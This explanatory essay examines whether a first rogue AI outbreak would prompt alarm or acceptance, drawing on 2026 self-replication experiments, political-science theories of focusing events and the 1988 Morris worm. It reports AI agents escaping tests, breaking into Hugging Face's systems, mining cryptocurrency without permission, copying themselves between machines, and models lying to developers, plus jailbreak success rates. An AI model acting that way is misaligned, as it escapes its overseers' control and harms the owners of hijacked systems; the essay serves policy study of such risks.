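# How the world would respond to a first rogue AI outbreak: alarm or acceptance

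## What a rogue AI outbreak would be and how the world might respond

A rogue AI outbreak is the spread of AI agents that run, copy themselves and pay for or steal computing power without any human's permission. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that carries out a task over many steps. It can browse the web, write and run code, send messages and spend money, with occasional or no human supervision. By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed an outbreak. But agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' computers, and researchers had watched models copy themselves between machines in laboratories. How governments, AI companies and the public would react to a real outbreak is an open question. Some earlier computer problems led to new laws and habits, but people learned to live with others, such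 as spam.

Much of the vocabulary for describing a rogue AI outbreak comes from earlier computer security problems. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. A botnet is a group of infected computers under remote control. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. A traditional worm follows instructions its author wrote in advance, and botnets and ransomware serve the people who operate them. A rogue AI agent would work out what to do as it went along, and it might have no owner for the police to arrest.

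### What an outbreak requires

In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, who tested AI models at the Alignment Research Center, named the underlying abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines copying more strictly. The agent must deploy a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the software that runs them, on other machines without human supervision. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the process into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up a copy on a computer and remaining there for a long time.

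An outbreak requires an agent to have a model's weights, the computing power to run them, and a way to keep copies running when people try to remove them. Computing power costs money, whether the agent's or somebody else's. An agent that can obtain enough money or computing power to keep itself running is self-sustaining. Weights are a model's trained parameters. Developers keep those of the strongest models on guarded servers, so an agent would have to steal its own. Open weights remove that barrier because they are published for anyone to download and run. Persistence matters just as much. If every copy disappears the first time an administrator cleans a machine, the incident ends quickly and does not become an outbreak.

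In an outbreak, the AI must also be running without its operator's permission. Ten thousand copies of an agent run by a company are not an outbreak, and neither is an AI worm directed by a criminal. The worm could become one, though, if the criminal loses control of it or goes to prison while the copies keep running.

### An outbreak that nobody finishes cleaning up

Suppose a small fraud ring runs AI agents on hijacked television boxes, and the police then arrest its members. Nobody controls the agents any more, but they keep carrying out petty scams, renting servers with the proceeds and copying themselves to more boxes. The number of hijacked boxes doubles every four days, growing from one thousand to over one million in forty days. At about that point a security company notices, and the story leads the news for a week. Internet providers block the traffic, payment firms close accounts,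 manufacturers send out updates, and within a month the number of hijacked boxes falls by 90%.

The last tenth of the infected boxes is the hardest to clear. A population that doubles every four days grows by about 19 percent a day, so defenders must clear about 16 percent of the infected boxes daily to keep it from growing. If they stopped with one hundred thousand left, the agents could make up the loss in two weeks. In practice, growth slows as easy targets run out, and the two sides reach a stalemate. A year later, sixty thousand boxes still host the agents, mostly in homes whose owners have never heard of the problem. Security staff have nicknamed the outbreak and cover it in a line of their monthly report.

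The story is invented, but its scale is plausible. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, expect a replicator on cheap household devices to double in a matter of days. They also ran a mid-sized model across 15 television boxes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), in a Chinese financial news outlet, they then calculated how many copies a real botnet called Kimwolf could have run. At its peak Kimwolf had more than two million devices, enough for about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined output of roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used in data centres. At the same ratio, the sixty thousand boxes in the example would run 4,000 very slow copies, with the combined output of one or two such chips. Agents that weak could commit a fair amount of petty fraud and not much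 else, which is one reason people might not be alarmed by them. Whether they stayed weak would depend on whether they could switch to better models as developers published them.

### How far AI systems had come by December 2026

AI models have become much better at copying themselves in tests since 2025. That year, the British government's AI Security Institute ran RepliBench on seven leading models, which did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and to keep their access to the machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade Research, covers more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent had to break into a machine, move a model onto it and get the copy to respond. An open-weight model with 122 billion parameters completed the whole sequence in 9 of 47 runs, excluding those in which it refused. A 35-billion-parameter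 model from the same family took full control of the target in 36 percent of its runs but never produced a working copy, so breaking in was easier than replicating. Models that companies keep on their own servers did far better. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that success on the full sequence rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. However, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* noted that the test servers had deliberately placed weaknesses, which made them easy targets.

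A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a laboratory worm built on open-weight models. On a closed network of Linux, Windows and household devices, it worked out a separate attack for each machine. It ran those models on computers it had already captured, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. No AI company could cut it off, because it didn't use any company's service. Patching a flaw stops a traditional worm that depends on it, but this worm could look for another flaw.

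In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether a rogue AI could do without powerful computers. A model of 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread a small model to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their success at the set-up stage rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when earlier copies left notes for later ones. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

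The study drew sharp criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of this. They call the result an upper bound and the date a rough estimate, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Saxton then put a much smaller model in charge of three devices at home, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. Kurtzer's points describe the experiment fairly,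 but they count for less against the forecast, which is based on how quickly small models have been improving.

Nobody has shown that a rogue AI could survive for long. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence for loss of control, including two 2025 studies of autonomous replication. Neither study demonstrated sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as finding resources, avoiding detection and growing. The 2026 experiments go well beyond those studies on copying, but they do not show agents covering their own costs for months while people hunt for them. In these experiments, the agents spread because researchers had given them that goal.

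Parts of a rogue AI outbreak have occurred separately outside the laboratory. Live Science describes an experimental agent, from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026 its models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classifies this incident as both breaking out and breaking in, but treats full escape, in which an AI system gets entirely beyond its developers' reach, as still hypothetical.

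### Five possible responses

Governments would probably have no agreed plan for an outbreak. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has since proposed one. Its *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity, with the crucial step between the third and the fourth, where people may no longer be able to reverse what has happened. The aim is to catch a warning shot, a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The television boxes are hard to place on this scale because the harm is small, which suggests a low level, but a year of effort has not reversed it.

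The world could accept an outbreak without anyone deciding to. Filters would catch most of the agents' scams, insurers would price in the rest, and people would stop paying attention. Sourbut describes ordinary cybercrime similarly, as "a fact of life" that costs trillions of dollars a year and is still largely manageable.

Better defence takes money and organisation but does not require restricting the AI industry. Companies would secure cheap devices, search for copies of the rogue AI and repair software faster, using AI for part of the work. Anthropic set a precedent by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Somani and colleagues regard firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient,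 and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of large resources before anyone notices.

A crackdown on inputs would restrict the rented computing, payment accounts and open weights that rogue agents depend on. Somani and colleagues already want governments to track computing resources. That would hinder agents that rent their machines but have little effect on those that steal them, as the laboratory worm did. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer Anthropic competes with Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. A ban on open weights after an outbreak could stop the next release of such a model but could not recall the copies people already have.

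Governments might instead try to slow or halt work on more capable AI models. The main obstacle is trust between rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that each developer would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and that comparable arms-control regimes took decades to build.

Governments might instead speed up AI development. Officials could decide that only stronger AI can catch rogue AI, or that a hostile country was behind the outbreak, and respond by building more data centres, spending more public money on AI and cutting rules. The case has some force, since defenders do benefit from capable models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge even of GLM-5.3. But each new generation of models could also go rogue. A government can quite easily improve its defences during a buildup,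 but it would find restraint much harder.

### When an event galvanizes and when it normalizes

An event is galvanizing if, two years later, it has led to binding rules or changed conduct. It is normalizing if, two years later, the harm continues but attention has faded. A binding rule is a law, regulation or enforceable order in force, which excludes bills, summit declarations and company promises. Changed conduct means that people act differently, for instance when manufacturers start updating old devices or AI companies hold back models they would otherwise have released. Infection counts and financial losses show whether the harm continues. Attention has faded once news coverage, parliamentary hearings and answers to opinion polls have returned to roughly where they were before the event. Two years is a judgement about what is long enough for a legislature to pass something and short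 enough to trace the result to its cause. If defenders wiped out an outbreak completely and no new rules or changes in conduct followed, it would be neither galvanizing nor normalizing.

The test also needs a baseline of existing rules, because these could not be counted as responses to an outbreak in, say, 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large AI developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

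An event can draw a lot of attention without leading to a useful response. After the television-box outbreak, an alarmed public might demand long sentences for the fraud ring and a ban on foreign-made boxes, while nobody paid for the updates that would clear the infected ones. If the ban became law, the outbreak would count as galvanizing even if the ban did little good, because the test measures only whether something changed, not whether the change was wise.

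One outbreak can also cause alarm about some of its effects and acceptance of others. Two years later, the law might require banks to check every account that an AI agent opens, while tens of thousands of infected devices in people's homes still run the rogue agents without any newspaper mentioning them.

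## Why some shocks change policy and others fade

Two disasters can do the same damage and have very different political results. Political scientists have spent half a century trying to explain why, and four of their theories are relevant to a rogue AI outbreak. All four are based on how American politics handled problems such as smog, oil spills and nuclear power, so they may fit other countries less well. They also disagree in places, and an actual outbreak could prove some of them wrong.

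### How public attention rises and falls

The oldest theory is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) described in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that Americans' alarm about a problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on a regular pattern. At first only some experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage they learn how much money a fix would take and that many of them would have to give up benefits. Interest then falls because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and others get bored, and a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage the problem stays in the background and occasionally returns to the news.

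Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is no longer exciting. The invented outbreak on television boxes fits these conditions well. Most households would never lose money to the agents, millions of people like cheap boxes and useful AI, and a box quietly running a program gives TV news little to show. Downs's theory therefore predicts a short period of alarm and promises, followed by a decline once people hear that a real clean-up would require replacing their devices or showing identification to rent a computer.

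Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments create during a period of public alarm almost always outlive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal anti-poverty agency in the United States that was still at work in 1972, after the public had moved on. Congress replaced the office soon afterwards, but Head Start, its preschool programme, survived. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the pattern across many policy areas by tracking when the federal government reorganised itself. Reorganisation peaked during the period of greatest public concern or in the one right after it. If AI follows the same course, a government that has not set up an agency or programme by the time interest drops is unlikely to do so later.

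Environmental protection, Downs's own example, fits his account less neatly. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that support for environmental protection had lasted, although few people still named pollution among the biggest problems. People can stop worrying about something and still want the government to deal with it, so fewer newspaper stories about rogue AI would be weak evidence that voters had accepted it. The evidence against Downs would be stronger if alarm stayed high for years while few people suffered, or collapsed before anyone had talked about costs.

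### Why a solution has to be ready

The political scientist John Kingdon, who published his theory in 1984, paid more attention to the people who write proposals. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that he designed it for problems that people can think about in more than one way. A rogue AI outbreak would be one, since police could treat it as fraud, trade officials as a fault in imported devices, and AI researchers as proof that developers cannot control their models.

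Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people notice a condition and decide it needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the national mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and someone waiting with a proposal has a chance to get it adopted.

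The chance to change policy after a shock is usually brief. A summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, a collection of guides for campaigners, lists what ends it: the problem seems to be fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most such chances pass before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can design a solution, so one may have to exist already.

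If Kingdon is right, an outbreak would lead to whatever rules people had already drafted, whether or not they suited it. After the television-box outbreak, a senator with a finished bill against foreign-made boxes would be well ahead of a colleague who had just started thinking about how AI agents pay for servers. It would count against the theory if a legislature designed a new kind of law after the outbreak and passed it while people were still alarmed. It would also count against the theory if the legislature failed to act when the public was alarmed, a suitable bill was ready and the government wanted it. A defender of the theory can explain away any failed prediction by deciding afterwards that the political mood was wrong, so a fair test has to establish which proposals existed, and who supported them, before the event.

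### Why some disasters move the agenda

Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open these windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests worse harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because officials who learn of a problem first can prepare their account of it or keep it quiet. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, using news coverage and congressional hearings to see whether these events had changed what politicians discussed.

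Damage alone did not explain the results. A community of seismologists and engineers wanted better preparation for earthquakes and used each new one to argue for it. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly talked about relief for victims and much less about the next storm. Oil spills produced pictures of dying birds, and environmental groups knew what they wanted done. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law after more than a decade of deadlock.

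Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents, and the damage from nuclear accidents was hard to see. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents saw proof that nuclear power was dangerous, supporters saw proof that the safety systems had worked, and Congress heard a great deal from both. Birkland argues that people use an event as evidence for their position, so its effect depends on who is organised to use it and how visible the harm is.

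A rogue AI outbreak looks most like a nuclear accident, because AI has organised critics and a much richer industry, and the damage would mostly be invisible. Birkland's theory suggests that there would be many hearings and a stalemate, unless the agents did something visible, such as stopping card payments in shops. The theory would be in doubt if an outbreak changed the agenda with no organised group pressing the case, or failed to change it despite visible harm and a well-prepared lobby. Whether laws change is a weaker test, because Birkland was mainly explaining what gets discussed. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, also caution that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

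An outbreak that grew over a year would not meet the original definition of a focusing event, which requires an event to be sudden. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues (2021) later refined the concept in *During Disaster* to better explain long crises.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to know why a policy can stay much the same for decades and then change within a few years. They studied eight American issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They recount in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but twenty years later thought it was dangerous and somehow devious.

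In its early years, nuclear power was what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A small group of officials and companies controlled the issue, and a simple, attractive idea kept outsiders away. In such a monopoly, the group can handle most complaints with small adjustments as long as the idea keeps its appeal. If it loses that appeal, other committees, courts and state governments feel entitled to step in. Their involvement attracts attention, which brings in still more of them. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare the process to a sandpile, where one more grain can start a landslide. A single large shock can set off the process, but so can minor events that add up.

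Crime policy in the late 1960s shows how quickly policy can change when attention rises. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased together, Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was also rising, and Baumgartner and colleagues cannot say which of the three kinds of attention mattered most. Institutions created in such periods often remain after attention moves on, and *Agendas and Instability in American Politics, Second Edition* (2010) describes some that last for decades.

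For AI, this theory predicts small adjustments as long as most people associate the technology with progress, and large changes if they come to associate it with danger. A minor outbreak might then change policy even if a worse one a few years earlier had not. Downs's theory suggests that later outbreaks would have less effect, because each repeat of an event is less exciting than the last. The disagreement matters a great deal if rogue AI arrives as a series of small outbreaks. Baumgartner and Jones would be wrong if AI's reputation collapsed, courts and new committees got involved, and policy still barely changed for years. But their theory is a poor guide to timing, since nobody can say in advance which event will set off a large change.

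A burst of attention can also help the industry. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm as well as criticism, and policy monopolies often begin during waves of enthusiasm. An outbreak that convinced people they needed AI to fight AI could create agencies and contracts that protected the industry for a generation.

### Would a warning shot lead to action?

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little until a warning shot comes, and to act after that. This expectation has four premises: the incident comes before AI is too powerful to stop, people blame AI for it, they treat it as evidence about more capable systems rather than as one company's bad product, and governments choose measures that reduce the danger.

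Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they say a warning may or may not come. They expect any warning to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligent one would not make clumsy mistakes that people could survive and learn from. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. A first outbreak on household devices fits their description of a warning, because its agents would probably be weak.

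They are equally doubtful that people would pay attention. AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in tests, and the response was more or less "a collective shrug". People could easily say that the tests were contrived, that the behaviour was rare, or that the model was playing a role. They expected the next attempt to be even less newsworthy. But they were writing in August 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in made it harder to dismiss such behaviour as confined to contrived tests.

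People could draw the wrong lesson even from a frightening event. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies argue that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. Companies could make the same argument after an outbreak, particularly if AI tools did most of the cleanup. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that investigators can usually find out exactly why an aeroplane crashed, which is how flying became so safe. Nobody can yet examine an AI model in comparable detail, so a developer might not know what to fix.

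Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence about governments is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts were worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or better at spreading. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, yet in August 2025 that work was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. They mention a partial exception in the United States, where the government seemed inclined to stop funding it. This is good evidence that governments can fail to restrict the suspected cause of a huge disaster. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond if everyone accepted the cause, and the cause of an AI outbreak could be either disputed or accepted.

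Governments can also respond forcefully against the wrong target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a minor AI disaster could similarly give officials the occasion to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were already worried about it. Their argument resembles Kingdon's in that it depends almost entirely on who is ready beforehand.

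Policy could arguably also change without a disaster. Politicians can usually wait for one without much personal risk, since the victims are mostly other people. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller incident first. If leaders came to believe this, they would take AI as seriously as a possible war. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

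I find the nuclear example less reassuring than it is meant to be.

The United States and the Soviet Union responded to the danger of nuclear weapons by building thousands of them, and they never agreed on terms for giving them up. Leaders who are afraid of AI might likewise decide to build it first. Many people also change their minds because of something vivid rather than an argument. A first outbreak of AI agents committing petty fraud from television boxes would not threaten any politician's life, so it could frighten leaders into acting only by getting them to think about what stronger agents might do.

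### What an effective warning shot would need

An incident has to meet three demanding conditions to help people who want limits on AI development. It must happen early enough for a response to work. It must make a strong impression quickly, because people get used to gradual change. It must also surprise them, since an event that everyone expected gives nobody a reason to reconsider.

The next requirement is attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an incident. People have to believe that AI was responsible, and politically that belief matters more than whether it is correct. There must then be a backlash against further AI development. An outbreak could easily fail to cause one, because the obvious reaction to a computer attack is to buy better defences. Finally, a well-prepared response must be available, with people in a position to promote it. Agreements between countries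 have further requirements, such as harm that crosses borders.

If there were seven such conditions and each independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold only about 8 percent of the time. This understates the chance of a large policy change, because the conditions tend to occur together and some of them aren't always needed. A sudden event is also more likely to be surprising, for example, and American crime policy changed in the 1960s without any single shock. The backlash condition also applies only to policies that restrain AI. A government could secure household devices or require banks to check AI agents' accounts while remaining enthusiastic about AI.

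### Two outbreaks with equal damage

Two hypothetical rogue AI outbreaks each cost their victims $600 million. One is sudden. On a Monday, agents escape from a test at a well-known AI company, copy themselves to thousands of rented servers and drain accounts at several payment firms. Shops in four countries cannot take cards for three days. On Tuesday the company confirms that the agents are its own.

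In the slow scenario, agents steal $30 million a month for twenty months, mostly through small false subscriptions. They run on altered open weights, and nobody learns who started them. The public hears the total only when a security company adds up the losses. The agents steal $360 million a year, which is less than 0.05% of ordinary cybercrime losses even if those are only $1 trillion a year.

Under all four theories, the sudden outbreak is more likely to change policy. It has the alarming event that starts Downs's cycle, and it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event almost exactly. It also gives anyone with a bill about AI testing a brief but excellent opportunity to promote it. The slow outbreak might never alarm the public. Its most likely route to policy change is the one Baumgartner and Jones describe, in which monthly losses would gradually damage AI's reputation until some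 minor new fraud brought in regulators who had previously stayed out.

But a named developer also encourages people to treat one careless company as the whole problem. Regulators could fine the company, its chief executive could resign, and everyone else could carry on as before. The slow outbreak offers no company to punish, so any law that followed would have to address something more general, such as insecure devices or how easily agents can open accounts. Such a law might be broader than one passed after the sudden outbreak, but it is unlikely to be passed, and a law is more likely after the sudden outbreak.

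### Questions for the cases

The computer attacks and AI incidents in the following sections differ too much for a simple count of successes and failures. These questions make it easier to compare them:

- Did the harm come suddenly and visibly, or did it build up?
- Whom or what did people blame, how quickly, and were they right?
- Which remedies existed beforehand, and who was ready to promote them?
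- Who would have had to pay for a remedy or give something up?
- Did new regulators, courts or legislators get involved, or did the same specialists stay in charge?
- Two years later, what had changed, and was the harm still going on?

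## The Morris worm of 1988 and the law used against it

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet and quickly lost control of it. The worm is the nearest precedent for a first rogue AI outbreak because it spread by itself, did more harm than Morris apparently wanted, and led the television news in Boston the next night. The internet then connected only about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government agencies and laboratories. The security researcher Steven Bellovin recalls in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that most people first heard the word "Internet" because of the worm.

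### Why it spread further than Morris intended

Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991). He released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. The worm could get into a machine by exploiting a debugging command in a common mail program, sending an overlong message to a program that looked up users, guessing passwords, or using arrangements that let people move between computers without a password.

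Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so each new copy checked whether the computer already had one. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines always report that they already had a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If all of them had got in, the rule would have left about 32 extra copies running. Computers slowed down or crashed under the load, although the worm had no instructions to damage anything.

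That mistake is also why people noticed the worm so quickly. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, consulted computer experts for its report on the incident, *Computer Security* (1989). They thought a slightly better worm could have stayed hidden for weeks while it altered files. The first rogue AI outbreak to make the news might also involve clumsy agents, and it would then be a poor guide to how well others could hide.

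Morris's motive is less certain than the court's account suggests. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who analysed the worm, pointed out that its code had no way to stop the spread. In *The Internet Worm* (1989), he thought it unlikely that Morris had started it by accident or had not meant it to spread widely. A Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably wanted it to spread undetected and made only "minimal efforts" to stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. He did contact a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for blocking the worm, but the warning took more than a day to reach many sites. Morris, then, probably meant the worm to spread but did not intend disruption on that scale. An AI company whose agents escaped from a deliberate test would be in a similar position.

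### The figure of 6,000 computers

Most accounts of the worm say that it infected about 6,000 computers, a number that comes from a television interview. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe how a Boston crew visited MIT on the Thursday evening, while they and their colleagues were analyzing the worm. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. The percentage was "a pure guess". Some reporters applied it to the whole internet and explained the calculation, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

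Nobody made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for one. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000 and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Thirty years later the FBI's anniversary page, *The Morris Worm*, still gave the figure of 6,000. Early estimates of a rogue AI outbreak could be as rough and last as long, particularly if the agents ran on household devices that nobody was monitoring.

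### How volunteers stopped it

Just before six on Thursday morning, Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a repair for the mail program. He also advised administrators to rename the software tools that the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. The repair didn't block the worm's other methods, and some repaired computers were infected again. One of Bostic's colleagues had worked out the attack on the user-lookup program by about eight o'clock, but his email went unread until the crisis was over. That night researchers at Purdue found another simple way to block the worm, and Bostic posted repairs for both the mail and user-lookup programs. Groups at MIT and Berkeley worked until morning to turn the worm back into readable code. By Friday evening most sites had removed it.

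Many administrators disconnected their computers to keep the worm out. This worked in the short run, but it cut them off from the email that carried the repairs. Some sites were still offline more than three weeks later.

Participants at a government meeting on 8 November gave almost all the credit to an "old-boy" network of specialists in Unix, the operating system that the worm attacked. These specialists ran many of the infected machines, often had the source code, and knew whom to call. The owners of the hijacked television boxes in the earlier example would have none of these advantages. The Morris worm also had a fixed set of methods, unlike the 2026 laboratory worm.

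### An emergency team without authority

The worm led to a lasting organisation within weeks. Scherlis, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent 72 hours helping to coordinate the response and did not want to do it again. He proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November DARPA's deputy director ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to create something like it, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December, and it later became the CERT Coordination Center. The dates suggest that the worm was enough to prompt the decision, although Spafford attributed it to a break-in to a military network on 29 November.

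CERT began with a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call. It collected reports of security flaws, put experts in touch and helped coordinate repairs. It could make recommendations but not enforce them. Kingdon's theory emphasises proposals that exist before a crisis, and the plan for CERT apparently didn't. But DARPA already sponsored the institute and could pay for the team without waiting for Congress, and no company had to give anything up.

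A more ambitious proposal failed. In a June 1989 report, GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to coordinate security policy for the whole internet. The adviser's office did not intend to do so, and GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". A House subcommittee chairman had asked GAO to look into the subject on 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm.

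### What happened to the software companies

The companies that sold the vulnerable software faced no new legal duties. More than a month after the worm, several had reportedly not supplied repairs for the two programs it exploited. Officials at one company told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 versions and that sending it to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. No software company took part in the meeting on 8 November. GAO wanted its proposed group to consider a policy on repairs, but it didn't recommend making companies liable for losses or setting them a deadline.

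Some people argued at the time that the software companies and the operators of infected machines deserved punishment more than Morris did. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. The comparison fits a university department that had bought a system it could not repair, but it fits the manufacturer much less well.

Fifteen years later, Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, found the same kinds of flaws in new software. More than a quarter of reported vulnerabilities were buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. The worm had used one to get in through the user-lookup program. Password storage had improved, since every modern version of Unix kept scrambled passwords in a file that ordinary users could not read. But Spafford thought it "appalling" that companies still sold software with buffer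 overflows.

### The case against Morris

The New York Times identified Morris within three days. His father was chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center, and much of the later debate was about Morris's character and how severely to punish him.

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, though GAO doubted that the law fitted the case. The act didn't define "access", for example, and it was unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its authorised use. In January 1990, Morris nevertheless became the first person convicted by a jury under the act. Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, the Associated Press (1990) reported. The judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

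Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended to cause any loss. In 1991 the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation. In the 1984 version of the law, Congress had required knowledge for both the access and the damage, but in 1986 it required intent instead and mentioned it only once, next to the access. The court also rejected his argument that his conduct was less serious when the worm entered other computers because he had permission to use some on the network.

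The ruling made it easier to convict someone whose experiment had gone wrong. It would have been less useful against a company whose AI agents broke into computers contrary to its instructions, since prosecutors would still have had to show that a person intended the access. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but lawyers still use laws of this kind. For example, a 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on a state computer-access law.

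### How the law came to cover too much

The computer-crime law grew out of an earlier scare. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager unwittingly hacks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016) reports that Reagan brought up the film a few days later with his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress. According to MEL Magazine, he asked whether "something like this" could really happen. A congressional hearing on computer security that year began with a clip from the film.

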